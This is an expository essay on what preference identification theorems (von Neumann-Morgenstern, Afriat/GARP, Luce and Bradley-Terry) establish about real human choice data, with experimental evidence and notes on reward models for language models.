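# Identification theorems for preferences, and what they establish about real human choice data

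## What it means for preferences to be identified

An identification theorem is a mathematical result about how much a person's choices can reveal about what the person values. Values can't be observed directly, so economists infer them from purchases, and psychologists from answers to questions of the form "this one or that one?" Both look for a numerical function that would account for the choices. Economists call it a utility function. Machine learning researchers, some of whom fit such functions to human judgments to train AI systems, call it a reward function. Several functions may account for the same choices equally well, and an identification theorem establishes how far they can differ, provided that the choices satisfy certain conditions, called axioms. The most familiar axiom is transitivity, which requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

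### Data, model and unknown

The vocabulary comes from econometrics. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, sorts more than two dozen uses of "identification" and builds them from a few parts. The data are what an observer could learn from unlimited observations of a given type, such as the exact probability that a person picks tea over coffee, rather than the seven picks out of ten that somebody recorded. The model is the set of assumptions about how the person behaves and how the observations are generated. The unknown is the quantity of interest, here a utility or reward function. Two candidates for the unknown are observationally equivalent if they predict the same data, so more data of that type cannot separate them. The unknown is identified if the data would determine it, either exactly or up to a stated class of equivalent candidates.

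Suppose a woman always picks tea over coffee, coffee over water and tea over water. Utilities of 10, 9 and 0 for tea, coffee and water reproduce her choices, and so do 10, 1 and 0. Her choices therefore identify her ranking of the drinks but not their utilities. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *identification*, give the general rule that a feature of an unknown object, such as her utility function, is identifiable if it is the same in all observationally equivalent candidates, meaning those that the data cannot distinguish.

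Whether the remaining ambiguity is harmful depends on the use. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats a source of data as a function f that turns a reward function R into observations, and an application as a function g that turns R into some output, such as the best course of action. The ambiguity is harmless if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). For a waiter with all three drinks on the tray, the ranking is enough. It isn't enough for a waiter who must choose between bringing coffee for certain and tossing a coin between tea and water, because the first set of numbers puts coffee at 9 against an average of 5 for the coin toss, and the second puts it at 1 against 5. This is partial identification, where the data narrow the unknown to a set of candidates that differ in ways that matter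 for the intended use.

The theorems on preferences share one form:

If the choices obey the axioms and the data are rich enough, the data determine the function up to a specified class of equivalent functions.

Lewbel points out that identification requires a model even in a purely experimental setting, because we cannot infer an unknown from observations without some assumption that links the two.

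### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced the best-known theory of this form in 1944. It concerns lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with a probability for each; a sure outcome is a lottery with one entry. A mixture of two lotteries p and r gives p with some probability λ strictly between 0 and 1, and r otherwise. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, states the theorem with three axioms, which hold for all lotteries p, q and r:

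- Order: the person can rank all the lotteries, ties allowed, and the ranking is transitive.
- Independence: if she prefers p to q, she also prefers any mixture of p with r to the mixture of q with r in the same proportions.
- Continuity: if she prefers p to q and q to r, then she prefers some mixture of p and r to q, and prefers q to some other mixture of p and r.

A person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that she prefers lottery p to lottery q exactly when the expected utility of p, Σ u(x)p(x), exceeds that of q. Another function u′ represents the same preferences if and only if u′ = au + b, where a is a positive number and b is any number, so u is called "unique up to positive scaling and shift".

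The core of the proof also gives a way to measure utility. An experimenter offers the tea drinker a choice between coffee for certain and a gamble that yields tea with probability f and water otherwise, then varies f until she is indifferent. The axioms guarantee that exactly one such f exists. If it is 0.9, and the utilities of water and tea are set to 0 and 1, then the utility of coffee is 0.9. Choices among sure drinks alone cannot determine this number.

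The values 0 for water and 1 for tea were arbitrary, like the zero point and degree size on a thermometer, so it is meaningless to call one outcome twice as good as another or to call an outcome's utility negative. Her 0.9 for coffee also can't be compared with another person's 0.7, because each person's utility function has its own a and b. Ratios of differences stay the same under every permitted rescaling, so the step from water to coffee is always nine tenths of the step from water to tea.

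Even these ratios don't measure how strongly she feels. Fishburn contrasts the theorem with Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 theory, in which the utility of money is a felt value that exists before a person considers any gamble. Someone may feel that $40 lies halfway between $0 and $100, and still be indifferent between $35 for certain and a coin toss for $0 or $100. The amount with a utility halfway between those of $0 and $100 would then be $40 in Bernoulli's function and $35 in von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The two functions rank sure outcomes in the same order but can rank gambles differently, and the theorem determines only von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which accounts for choices among gambles.

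*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives the proofs of existence and uniqueness in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step, so the mathematics is not in doubt. Any doubt about applying the theorem to a particular person must be about whether its assumptions hold for that person.

### From existence to estimation

Four kinds of result are easily confused. A representation theorem shows that choices obeying given axioms can be described as maximising some function u. A uniqueness result lists the other functions that would describe those choices equally well; for von Neumann and Morgenstern, these are the functions au + b with a > 0. An identification result shows that unlimited data from a particular source would determine the function up to a stated class. A consistency result shows that a particular procedure's estimates approach the right answer as the data grow.

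Uniqueness is not enough for identification when the data cover fewer comparisons than the axioms do. The uniqueness of u depends on preferences over a whole continuum of lotteries, and Fishburn notes that on a more limited set, transformations other than scaling and shifting may also preserve the ranking. The tea drinker's three choices are an extreme case. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019) observe that decision theorists often discuss identification while presuming access to the full preference relation. They study what a finite experiment can achieve. If a choice of x over y shows only that x is at least as good as y, then a person who is indifferent between everything could have produced any record of choices. They therefore assume that preferences are continuous (nearby options get similar treatment) and "locally strict", meaning that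 wherever x is at least as good as y, there are options close to x and y for which the preference is strict. With some technical conditions, every sequence of preferences that fits the growing record then converges to the true one.

Uniqueness does not guarantee consistency, as Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) show in *Recovering Utility*. Suppose an analyst already knows a person's preferences perfectly, and at stage k reports the utility function v/k plus a constant, where v is a correct utility function. Every report is correct, because positive scaling and adding a constant leave the preferences unchanged. But the reports converge to a constant function, which represents complete indifference. The remedy is to fix the scale and the constant. If the outcomes are sums of money between a and b, more money is never worse, and the analyst sets u(a) = 0 and u(b) = 1, then the utilities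 converge whenever the preferences do.

The same paper shows that this convergence may be slow. For noisy choices between options described by d numbers, and under a smoothness condition, the guaranteed bound on the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2d)), where n is the number of choices. With five numbers per option, halving the bound takes about a thousand times as many choices. This is a worst-case guarantee, and estimation may go faster in practice, but preferences that can be identified from unlimited data may still take a very large number of choices to estimate accurately.

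### Which axioms can data refute?

Observing a person choose A over B, B over C, and C over A is enough to refute transitivity. But if the person has a consistent ranking, no finite set of observations can refute the further claim that a utility function represents it. *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content* (Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya, 2010) shows more generally that the refutable part of a theory consists of axioms that rule out some finite combination of possible observations, and that data cannot refute the rest.

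Which assumptions can be tested depends on which observations are possible. The order axiom includes completeness, the assumption that a person can rank any two options. An experiment that forces a choice on every question cannot detect when a person has no ranking, because it always gets an answer. The assumption of an unlimited domain, that she has preferences over all lotteries, even those she has never been offered, is untestable for a similar reason.

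Continuity fails if someone prefers p to q and q to r, yet no mixture of p and r, however close to p, is better than q. Testing mixtures one at a time can't establish this, because after trying 99 percent p and then 99.9 percent, an experimenter always has a closer mixture left to try. Fishburn calls the axiom "more a concession to our system of real numbers" than an intuitive principle of rationality. Mononen proves in *The Empirical Content of Expected Utility* that continuity adds no refutable content when the independence axiom takes a strong form, but does add some under the weaker forms in common use.

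A dataset may fail to test an axiom that is refutable in principle. *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data* (Lim and Strzalecki, 2026) shows how easily this happens, using the paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. A person chooses between two lotteries that share a large chance of the same prize, then chooses again after the experimenter replaces the shared prize with another. The shared part cancels out when expected utilities are compared, so a person who switches from one lottery to the other has no von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function. Yet a line-by-line computer check of the independence axiom finds no violation, because the axiom links choices between mixtures to a choice between the unmixed lotteries, which the person was never asked to make.

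Lim and Strzalecki repair this with a stronger axiom that compares the differences between lotteries directly. They conclude that if an experimenter draws the prizes at random from a continuous range, then with probability one some utility function fits all of a person's answers, whatever they are. They checked choices13k, the largest collection of choices between pairs of lotteries, whose questions were drawn at random. They found no violations of expected utility, but none of the questions could have exposed one. The absence of violations is evidence for an axiom only if the questions made violations possible. When they also required that more money be better, 2,035 of 4,741 people had faced questions that could expose a violation, and 414 of them committed one.

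### Noise and misspecification

People also answer the same question differently on different days, so every application adds an assumption about error. In *Duhemian Themes in Expected Utility Theory*, the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin relates this to an old argument about science. According to that argument, observations bear on a theory only together with the assumptions behind the observations, so a failed prediction doesn't settle whether to give up the theory or one of those assumptions.

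The assumptions about noise vary widely in strength. *Recovering Utility* assumes only that the person chooses the better option more than half the time, by some fixed margin, and lets the error rate vary almost freely from pair to pair. The common logit model makes the stronger assumption that the log-odds of a choice are proportional to the difference in expected utility. The frequency of a choice then reveals the size of a preference as well as its direction, but error becomes harder to tell from a broken axiom. Suppose 80 percent of people choose $3,000 for certain over an 80 percent chance of $4,000, and the experimenter then divides both chances of winning by four. Independence implies that the underlying preference stays the same. But the difference in expected utility is now a quarter of what it was, so for a single utility function with logit noise the 80 percent falls to about 59,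 even though nobody's underlying preferences violate independence. In the version that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran in 1979, the share fell to 35 percent, and logit noise around a single utility function can't push it below half.

A model is misspecified when no member of the assumed family generated the data. The person may not satisfy the axioms, or the assumption about noise may be false. As the data grow, the estimate still usually converges to the best-fitting wrong model, which is the member of the family closest to the data by the estimator's measure of closeness. Statisticians call that model's parameter the pseudo-true value. It generally depends on which questions the observer asked and how often, so two analysts who ask the same person different questions can get different utility functions, each estimated very precisely.

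In language model training, the usual method infers the size of an improvement from how often people prefer the improved response. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that correcting an obvious spelling mistake and correcting dangerous medical advice would both win almost every comparison, so the method scores them as equally large. They also asked people what they would pay for each improvement, across more than 25,000 pairs of responses. A model trained on these answers predicted further answers with less than half the squared error of a model trained on comparisons alone. Part of that margin comes from training the first model on the same quantity it had to predict, so the spelling example is the stronger argument against inferring size from comparisons alone.

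### Three kinds of data

Identification theorems for preferences deal mainly with three kinds of record. The oldest in economics is the record of purchases under budgets, where prices and income determine what else the buyer could have bought. Afriat's theorem gives the conditions under which some utility function could have produced such a record. The second kind is the pairwise comparison, in which a person picks one of two options. The usual model is Bradley-Terry, in which the log-odds of a choice equal the difference between the two options' scores. The third is the sequence of actions, such as a driver's route through a city. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from such sequences using a behavioural model, which is an assumed rule linking what a person wants to what the person does.

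Each theorem is a conditional, so it doesn't apply to anyone who breaks an axiom even once. Applied researchers know this and use the theorems anyway, often for good reasons. *Reinterpreting demand estimation* (2025), a paper on the models economists use to predict what consumers will buy, treats those models as "misspecified but approximately correct", which is probably the most that anyone would claim for a model of human choice. But the theorems assume that the axioms hold exactly, and their conclusions are about exact classes of functions. Nothing in their form guarantees that the error in the conclusion will be small when a dataset satisfies the axioms only roughly.

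## Recovering utility from purchases under budgets

A purchase under a budget is more informative than a choice between two options because the buyer turns down many alternatives at once. Suppose tea costs 1 a packet and coffee costs 2, and a shopper with a budget of 10 buys 2 packets of tea and 4 of coffee, written (2, 4). She passed over every other bundle that costs 10 or less, so economists call (2, 4) "directly revealed preferred" to all of them. She strictly prefers (2, 4) to any bundle that costs less than 10, provided that she always wants more. If a cheaper bundle were as good as (2, 4), she could have afforded that bundle plus a little more of both drinks, which she would have liked better than what she bought.

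### From Samuelson to Afriat

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to build the theory of demand on such comparisons alone. His condition, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, rules out direct contradictions: if one bundle is directly revealed preferred to another, the reverse must not also hold. Samuelson thought this was enough to recover a utility function. With two goods it is enough for one to exist, but with three a shopper can obey the weak axiom and still go round in a circle. Here she spends 10 on each of three days:

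| Prices of tea, coffee, sugar | Cost of A = (1, 2, 2) | Cost of B = (2, 1, 2) | Cost of C = (2, 2, 1) | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3 | 10 | 11 | 9 | A |
| 3, 2, 1 | 9 | 10 | 11 | B |
| 1, 3, 2 | 11 | 9 | 10 | C |

She chose A over C, C over B and B over A. Any two of these purchases are consistent with each other, but no utility function can rank the bundles in a way that fits all three.

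Hendrik Houthakker closed the gap in 1950 with the strong axiom, which rules out cycles of revealed preference of any length. He and Samuelson worked with an idealised demand function, which gives one bundle for every combination of prices and income. In 1967 Sydney Afriat started instead from the data an observer has, a finite list of purchases. Hal Varian restated Afriat's condition in 1982 as the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), the form most researchers now use. If a chain of direct revealed preferences leads from bundle x to bundle y, GARP requires that x was not strictly cheaper than y when the shopper bought y. Unlike the strong axiom, GARP allows someone to buy different bundles on two days with the same prices and income, since they may be indifferent between them.

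Afriat's theorem connects GARP to utility. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give it as an equivalence between three statements about purchases x₁, …, x_T at prices p₁, …, p_T, where p·x is the cost of bundle x at prices p:

1. The purchases satisfy GARP.
2. There are numbers Uᵢ and λᵢ > 0, one pair for each purchase, such that Uᵢ ≤ Uⱼ + λⱼ pⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ) for all i and j.
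3. Some continuous, increasing and concave utility function fits the purchases, in the sense that each has at least as much utility as anything else the shopper could then afford.

Uᵢ is the utility of bundle i, and λⱼ is the value of an extra unit of money on the day of purchase j. The inequality puts a ceiling on bundle i: it can't be worth more than bundle j plus the value of the extra money that i would have cost that day. Finding the numbers is a routine problem in linear programming. Afriat's proof then builds a utility function from them:

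u(x) = the smallest, over all purchases j, of Uⱼ + λⱼ pⱼ·(x − xⱼ).

A shopper who buys (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) and (4, 2) at prices (2, 1) violates GARP. Each bundle cost 10 when she bought it, and the other would have cost 8, so each is strictly revealed preferred to the other. The theorem's inequalities also have no solution. They require U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂ and U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁, and adding these gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

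Now suppose she buys (6, 2) at the first prices and (2, 6) at the second. Each purchase costs 10, and the other bundle would have cost 14 at the same prices, so neither choice reveals a preference between the two, and GARP holds. The inequalities become U₁ ≤ U₂ + 4λ₂ and U₂ ≤ U₁ + 4λ₁. With both λs equal to 1, they hold when (U₁, U₂) is (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, 0). Afriat's formula turns each pair into a utility function that fits both purchases perfectly. The first function ranks (6, 2) higher, the second ranks (2, 6) higher, and the third ranks them equally.

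A consumer's two purchases can satisfy GARP without revealing which one she prefers. GARP guarantees that some utility function fits the purchases, but identifying her preference between them would require every utility function that fits to rank them the same way.

### Why purchases cannot refute concavity

The theorem's third statement includes concavity, although GARP has no corresponding condition. If a shopper always wants more and some utility function fits a finite list of their purchases, then a concave one fits too. The formula above always produces one, because taking the lowest of several planes at each point gives a concave surface.

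This is odd, because concavity is a substantial claim about taste. A shopper with concave utility who is indifferent between a bundle of mostly tea and a bundle of mostly coffee likes an even mixture of the two at least as much. Plenty of people dislike mixtures of some goods, but their purchases on straight budget lines can't reveal this. The mixture costs the average of the two bundles, so whatever the prices, at least one of the bundles costs no more than the mixture. A shopper who dislikes the mixture can therefore always afford something better, and never buys the mixture. Another shopper, who likes the mixture just as much as the two bundles, could make all the same purchases.

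Chambers and colleagues, in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, trace the problem to Afriat's definition of a fit. Earlier writers wanted a utility function that reproduced demand exactly. Afriat required only that each purchase be among the best affordable bundles, so the consumer might have liked another affordable bundle just as much.

An assumption that purchase data can't refute may still affect the preferences recovered from the data. In 1982 Varian worked out bounds on how a shopper ranks bundles she never bought, given her purchases and the assumption that she doesn't dislike mixtures. Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2013), in an early version of *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences*, give a case where the bounds are wrong. An investor divides her money between two assets, each of which pays out in one of two equally likely states of the world. Her utility is the square root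 of the larger payout plus a quarter of the square root of the smaller, so she likes extremes. She makes two choices, both optimal for her. From these choices, Varian's bounds imply that she prefers payouts of (1.390, 1.390) to payouts of (0.390, 1.806). But her utility is about 1.47 for the first pair and 1.50 for the second, so she actually prefers the second.

Such preferences matter for choices under risk and choices about sharing money with others, and both are common subjects of budget experiments.

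### What would determine the ranking

More purchases help, but even a complete demand function, which gives the purchase under every budget, doesn't in general determine a unique preference. Andreu Mas-Colell gave conditions in 1978 under which it does. As Chambers and colleagues summarise his result, demand must satisfy an "income-Lipschitz" condition, which limits how sharply purchases can change when income changes slightly, and a boundary condition, which concerns prices close to zero. Suppose an observer sees purchases from a sufficiently rich sequence of budgets and, after each one, picks any preference that fits all the purchases so far. Under Mas-Colell's conditions, these preferences converge to the one that explains the whole demand function.

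Mas-Colell's result assumes a demand function with a single best bundle at each combination of prices and income. This excludes the investor who likes extremes, since she has two best bundles at some prices. The result therefore shows how much budgets can reveal about people who meet its conditions, but purchases alone can't confirm that a given person meets them.

Chambers and colleagues instead use data from an experimenter who offers the investor pairs of bundles. The experimenter can learn whether she prefers (1.390, 1.390) or (0.390, 1.806) by asking her to pick one. For the estimates to converge to her true preference, the bundles offered must eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible bundle, and the questions must cover every pair of the bundles used. The candidate preferences must also be locally strict and form a closed set, meaning that a sequence of admissible preferences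 can never converge to an inadmissible one.

The theorem fails without the last condition. Suppose a man prefers more money to less, and an experimenter asks him about amounts between 0 and 1 but never about exactly 0. His answers also fit another utility function, which falls from 1 at zero to 0 at some tiny amount and then rises back to 1, as long as that tiny amount is smaller than any in the experiment. If the experimenter adds smaller amounts, a function with an even earlier dip will still fit. In the limit, these functions imply that he is indifferent between no money and any amount of money.

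For bundles of goods, an experimenter can meet both requirements by admitting all preferences that satisfy a weak form of transitivity and strictly favor a bundle with more of every good. If the person sometimes errs, the experimenter can choose the preference that contradicts the fewest answers. This estimate also converges, provided the person picks the better bundle more than half the time.

### Measuring how badly GARP fails

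GARP either holds or fails, and a single inconsistency in a long record of purchases is enough to fail it. Afriat therefore proposed a measure of how serious a failure is, the critical cost efficiency index. For a given number e between 0 and 1, a purchase counts as preferred to another bundle only if the other bundle cost no more than e times what the shopper spent. Lowering e removes comparisons, starting with those where the other bundle cost nearly as much as the shopper spent. The index is the largest e at which the remaining comparisons satisfy GARP.

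For the shopper who bought (2, 4) and (4, 2), the index is 0.8. Each of her purchases cost 10 when the other bundle cost 8, so the contradiction persists for any e above 0.8. At 0.8, her choices are consistent with indifference between the two bundles. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret a score below 1 as overspending, meaning that the person pays more than necessary to reach a given level of utility. A score of 0.95 means that, for some utility function, each purchase has higher utility than any bundle that would have cost over 5 percent less.

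Several rival indices can give quite different impressions of the same data. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines three besides Afriat's. One is the largest share of purchases that are mutually consistent, which for the same shopper is one half. The "money pump" index is the share of her spending that a trader could extract by exploiting the contradiction. The trader buys each bundle on the day it costs 8 and sells it to her on the day she pays 10, for a profit of 4 on her total spending of 20, or 20 percent. The last index values each comparison at the price difference between its two bundles and finds the smallest total an observer must discard to restore consistency, here 2 out of 20, or 10 percent.

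All these indices measure how far purchases depart from maximizing a utility function, not how precisely the purchases determine one. The shopper who bought (6, 2) and (2, 6) has a perfect efficiency score of 1, but we still don't know how she ranks the two bundles.

### How often people satisfy GARP

The best-known large experiment is by Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*. They recruited 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each participant made 25 choices on a computer, each time dividing points between two accounts by picking a position on a sloping line. The slope set the rate for trading points in one account for points in the other, so the lines worked like budgets with varying prices. The computer drew the lines at random, so many of them crossed. At the end, it picked one round and one account, with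 equal chances, and the participant was paid 25 euro cents for each point in that account in that round.

The average efficiency index was 0.881. In the 2011 working version, Choi and colleagues report that 269 people, or 22.8 percent, had no violations, and that 45.2 percent scored above 0.95, a threshold Varian had suggested. These counts ignore differences of up to one point, to allow for imprecise mouse movements. The average was 0.920 for people under 35 and 0.843 for those aged 65 and over. An earlier run with 93 students and staff at Berkeley averaged higher, at 0.954, even though they faced 50 budgets each and so had more opportunities to contradict themselves.

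More than three quarters of a broad sample therefore violated the axiom on which Afriat's theorem depends, most of them by amounts that look modest in money terms. Whether to count them as utility maximisers who occasionally make mistakes is partly a matter of convention, since no theory implies a cutoff of 0.95.

A participant can satisfy GARP and still choose badly. Someone who puts every point into the first account in every round satisfies it, as if maximising the number of points in that account. But the accounts were equally likely to pay, so whenever points in the first account were more expensive, this person could have had the same chance of a larger payoff by putting everything into the second. To detect such behaviour, Choi and colleagues added the mirror image of each of a person's 25 choices, with the two accounts swapped. Someone who cares only about the money and its probabilities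 should treat the accounts alike, so the combined 50 choices should still be consistent. The average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733, and only 24 people had no violations. Very few had put everything into the same account throughout, so most of the fall came from less blatant choices.

The paper offers several explanations for violations of GARP. People miscalculate or misclick, they simplify a problem that is too much trouble to solve, or their preferences depend on something that changes between rounds, such as a reference point. But someone who simplifies a hard problem by following an easy rule may also satisfy GARP because the rule does, and the utility function recovered from their choices then describes the rule.

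*The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) reviews several smaller experiments, whose results vary widely. Reinhard Sippel gave people 10 budgets over eight goods that they had to consume during the session, and 57 percent violated GARP, though few did so severely. Philippe Février and Michael Visser used five budgets over six varieties of orange juice and found that 30 percent of participants were inconsistent. Aurelio Mattei used 20 budgets over eight goods, mostly school supplies, and fewer than 4 percent of participants fell below an index of 0.95. Panels that track individual households' purchases also contain many violations, but most of these waste little money.

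Chen and colleagues tested whether people who choose consistently in an experiment also shop consistently. From a supermarket chain in southern China, they obtained the records of 6,144 customers who had bought both meat and vegetables in each of 24 consecutive months, and 1,055 of these customers then made 22 choices in an experiment much like the Dutch one. Their consistency scores in the experiment were uncorrelated with their scores for shopping, whichever index the researchers used. A further 302 customers divided money between risky accounts, divided money between themselves and others, and chose among foods. Their consistency scores on these tasks were moderately correlated with one another.

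Noisy measurement may be part of the explanation. The supermarket scores also correlated only weakly across years and across types of food, and a noisy score can't correlate strongly with anything. The researchers computed the price of meat in a given month from the shelf prices of what the customer bought, so someone who switched from mince to steak appears to have faced higher meat prices. Still, the result makes it hard to treat consistency as a fixed trait that an analyst can measure in one setting and assume in another. It also seems at odds with the Dutch study, where people whose consistency index was one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 percent more household wealth, even after adjustment for income and education. Both findings could be true if the experiment measures something that matters for managing money but hardly matters for buying groceries.

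### When passing is cheap

Like the axioms of expected utility, GARP may hold only because the data had little chance of violating it. In 1987 Stephen Bronars suggested measuring that chance by simulating shoppers who pick a random point on each budget line. The share who violate GARP is the power of the test.

In the worked examples, a shopper who picks a random point on each of the two budget lines passes the test eight times out of nine. The lines cross at 3⅓ packets of each drink. The choices contradict each other only if the shopper buys less than 3⅓ packets of tea on the day tea is cheap and less than 3⅓ packets of coffee on the day coffee is cheap. Each line runs from 0 to 10 packets of the cheap drink, so each of these purchases has a probability of one third, and both happen one time in nine.

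The Dutch experiment was far more demanding. Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 random choosers, and all of them violated GARP, with an average index of 0.659. Only about 5 percent of them scored above 0.925, compared with more than half of the real participants, so the design alone does not explain the participants' near-consistency.

Market data are usually much weaker. If income rises and prices stay the same, the new budget line lies wholly outside the old one. The shopper can now afford what she bought before, but could not have afforded then what she buys now. Her later bundle is therefore revealed preferred to the earlier one whatever she buys, and her choices cannot contradict each other. Richard Blundell, Martin Browning and Ian Crawford pointed out in 2003 that annual household data come close to this, because incomes grow over time while relative prices change little. Nearly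 any household would pass GARP on such data. The data also reveal little about a household's tastes, because rising income produces the same comparisons for nearly every household.

Crawford and Tian prove that GARP becomes easier to satisfy as the number of goods grows. In their illustration with two budgets, about 82 percent of all possible pairs of purchases satisfy GARP when there are two goods, and about 95 percent do when there are three. For a fixed number of purchases, the share of possible combinations that fails shrinks exponentially as goods are added, provided that price ratios stay within limits and continue to vary across goods.

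The test loses power as the number of goods grows because cycles become rarer. In any cycle, the shopper must have been able to afford at least one bundle at prices higher on average than those she paid for it. This is possible only if she spent heavily on the few goods whose prices hadn't risen. Such spending is common with two goods but rare with hundreds, because nearly all ways of dividing a budget among hundreds of goods spread the money thinly, much as nearly all long runs of coin tosses come out close to half heads. The cost of a thinly spread bundle follows the average price. Crawford and Tian's simulations, calibrated to supermarket scanner data, suggest that the effect is large in practice. Better design can slow the loss of power but doesn't prevent it.

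Random choice is a crude benchmark. Real shoppers don't spread their money evenly over every product, and someone who follows habit or advertising may buy much more of some products than others. A test's power depends on where people choose as well as on where the budgets lie, so Andreoni and colleagues also simulate alternatives from the choices that people actually made. One of their examples is an experiment on sharing money, in which fewer than 10 percent of people violated GARP. The test still had power because the budgets crossed near the points where most people chose, so small changes in behaviour would have produced violations.

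### The cost of choosing a formula

Few researchers stop at Afriat's utility function, because it has two numbers for every purchase, none with an obvious psychological meaning, and many other functions fit the data equally well. They usually choose a family of functions with one or two parameters, such as a single number for risk aversion, and find the member that fits best. This yields a unique answer, but only because they considered no functions outside the family. If the person's true utility function is outside it, this method cannot recover it.

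Halevy and colleagues separate the error due to the family from the error due to the person. Take a candidate utility function and one purchase, and find the cheapest bundle that the function rates as highly as the purchase. If that bundle would have cost 9 when the person spent 10, the function and the purchase disagree by 10 percent of the budget. Combine these percentages over all purchases, and choose the member of the family for which the total is smallest. Even the best of all possible utility functions leaves some disagreement if the person violated GARP, and this part is a measure of inconsistency that Varian proposed in 1990. The remainder is misspecification, the extra misfit that results from insisting on the chosen family:

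total misfit = inconsistency + misspecification.

Suppose an analyst assumes that both shoppers have utility xᵃy¹⁻ᵃ, where x and y are the quantities of tea and coffee, and takes the average disagreement as the total misfit. The best value of a is one half for both. The shopper who bought (6, 2) and (2, 6) satisfies GARP, so her inconsistency is zero and her total misfit of about 2 percent is all misspecification. The shopper who bought (2, 4) and (4, 2) has a total misfit of 20 percent. Cutting just one of her two budgets by a fifth (strictly, slightly more) is enough to remove the contradiction, so 10 percentage points come from inconsistency and the other 10 from the formula. An analyst who saw only the total might have attributed all of it to inconsistency.

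Choices under risk can be consistent with some utility function without fitting expected utility, the usual formula. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019) ran an experiment with students and a large panel of the US population. They found that most people's choices were consistent with some utility function but not with subjective expected utility, in which people supply their own probabilities. Most people responded to price changes in the direction that the theory predicts, but not closely enough to satisfy it in full.

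Halevy and colleagues reanalysed the Berkeley data with a model that adds to expected utility a parameter for the extra weight a person gives to disappointing or pleasing outcomes. Using expected utility alone increased the misspecification by less than 10 percent for about a third of the participants, and by more for the others. The simpler formula was therefore a good approximation for that third.

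They also fitted the broader family in the standard way, by minimising the distance between the bundles the formula predicts and those people chose. For several participants, one method classified the person as averse to disappointment and the other as drawn to the chance of a pleasant surprise, although both used the same choices and the same family of functions. In the published version, Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2018) report a new experiment comparing the two methods, in which theirs predicted people's choices significantly better.

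## Recovering scores from pairwise comparisons

A single pairwise choice reveals less than a purchase, but when people answer the same question many times, the frequencies are also informative. If people pick tea over coffee 60 percent of the time and coffee over water 95 percent of the time, we can infer that the gap in value between coffee and water is larger than the gap between tea and coffee, and calculate how much larger, only under certain conditions.

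### Luce's choice axiom

The psychologist Duncan Luce gave the best-known conditions in the 1950s. Let p(a, A) be the probability that a person picks option a from a menu A, and let p(B, A) be the probability that her pick falls somewhere in a smaller menu B contained in A. Luce's choice axiom, as Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, state it, is

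p(a, A) = p(a, B) × p(B, A) for every a in B.

Suppose a woman picks tea 60 percent of the time, coffee 30 percent and water 10 percent when offered all three. She picks a hot drink 90 percent of the time, so under the axiom, she picks tea with probability 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, when offered only tea and coffee. The odds of tea against coffee are 2 to 1 whether or not water is available.

For any two options a and b in a menu A, we can apply the axiom to the menu {a, b}, once for a and once for b. Dividing one equation by the other gives p(a, A)/p(b, A) = p(a, b)/p(b, a), where p(a, b) is the probability of picking a when b is the only alternative. The odds between two options therefore do not depend on what else is on offer, a property called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

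Scores follow in two steps. Choose any option z as a yardstick, and let v(a) be the odds of a against z. The odds of a against b must then be v(a)/v(b) in every menu. Since the probabilities within a menu add up to one,

p(a, A) = v(a) / Σ v(b), where the sum runs over all b in A.

If water's score is set to 1, tea scores 6 and coffee scores 3. Any other scores that fit the comparisons must have the same ratios, so the scores are unique up to a common positive multiplier, and their logarithms are unique up to an added constant.

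The derivation assumes that no choice between two options is ever certain. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that without this assumption, a person satisfies the axiom exactly when she chooses as if in two stages. She first narrows the menu to the best options, using a fixed preference that obeys a version of Samuelson's weak axiom, and the scores then determine how often she picks each of those. On this account, the scores describe only how she breaks ties, perhaps out of habit. If she picks every drink at least occasionally, her frequencies fit both this account, with all the drinks tied for best, and the usual one, in which a higher score means that she values the drink more. Showing that her choices satisfy the axiom therefore doesn't establish which account is right.

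Independence of irrelevant alternatives is also a strong assumption. Suppose she picks tea and coffee equally often, and the waiter adds a second, identical cup of tea. All three cups have the same score, so the axiom implies that she now takes tea two thirds of the time. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this kind of objection in 1960, and experimenters have since found other additions to a menu that shift the odds between the original options.

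### The Bradley-Terry model

For menus of two, Luce's formula becomes p(a, b) = v(a)/(v(a) + v(b)). With r(a) for the logarithm of v(a), this is the same as

log-odds of a over b = r(a) − r(b).

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed this model in 1952. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the model is now the usual basis of reward models for language models. An annotator reads a prompt x and two responses, and picks the better one. Developers then train a neural network to give each response y a score r(x, y), so that differences between scores predict the annotators' picks as well as possible.

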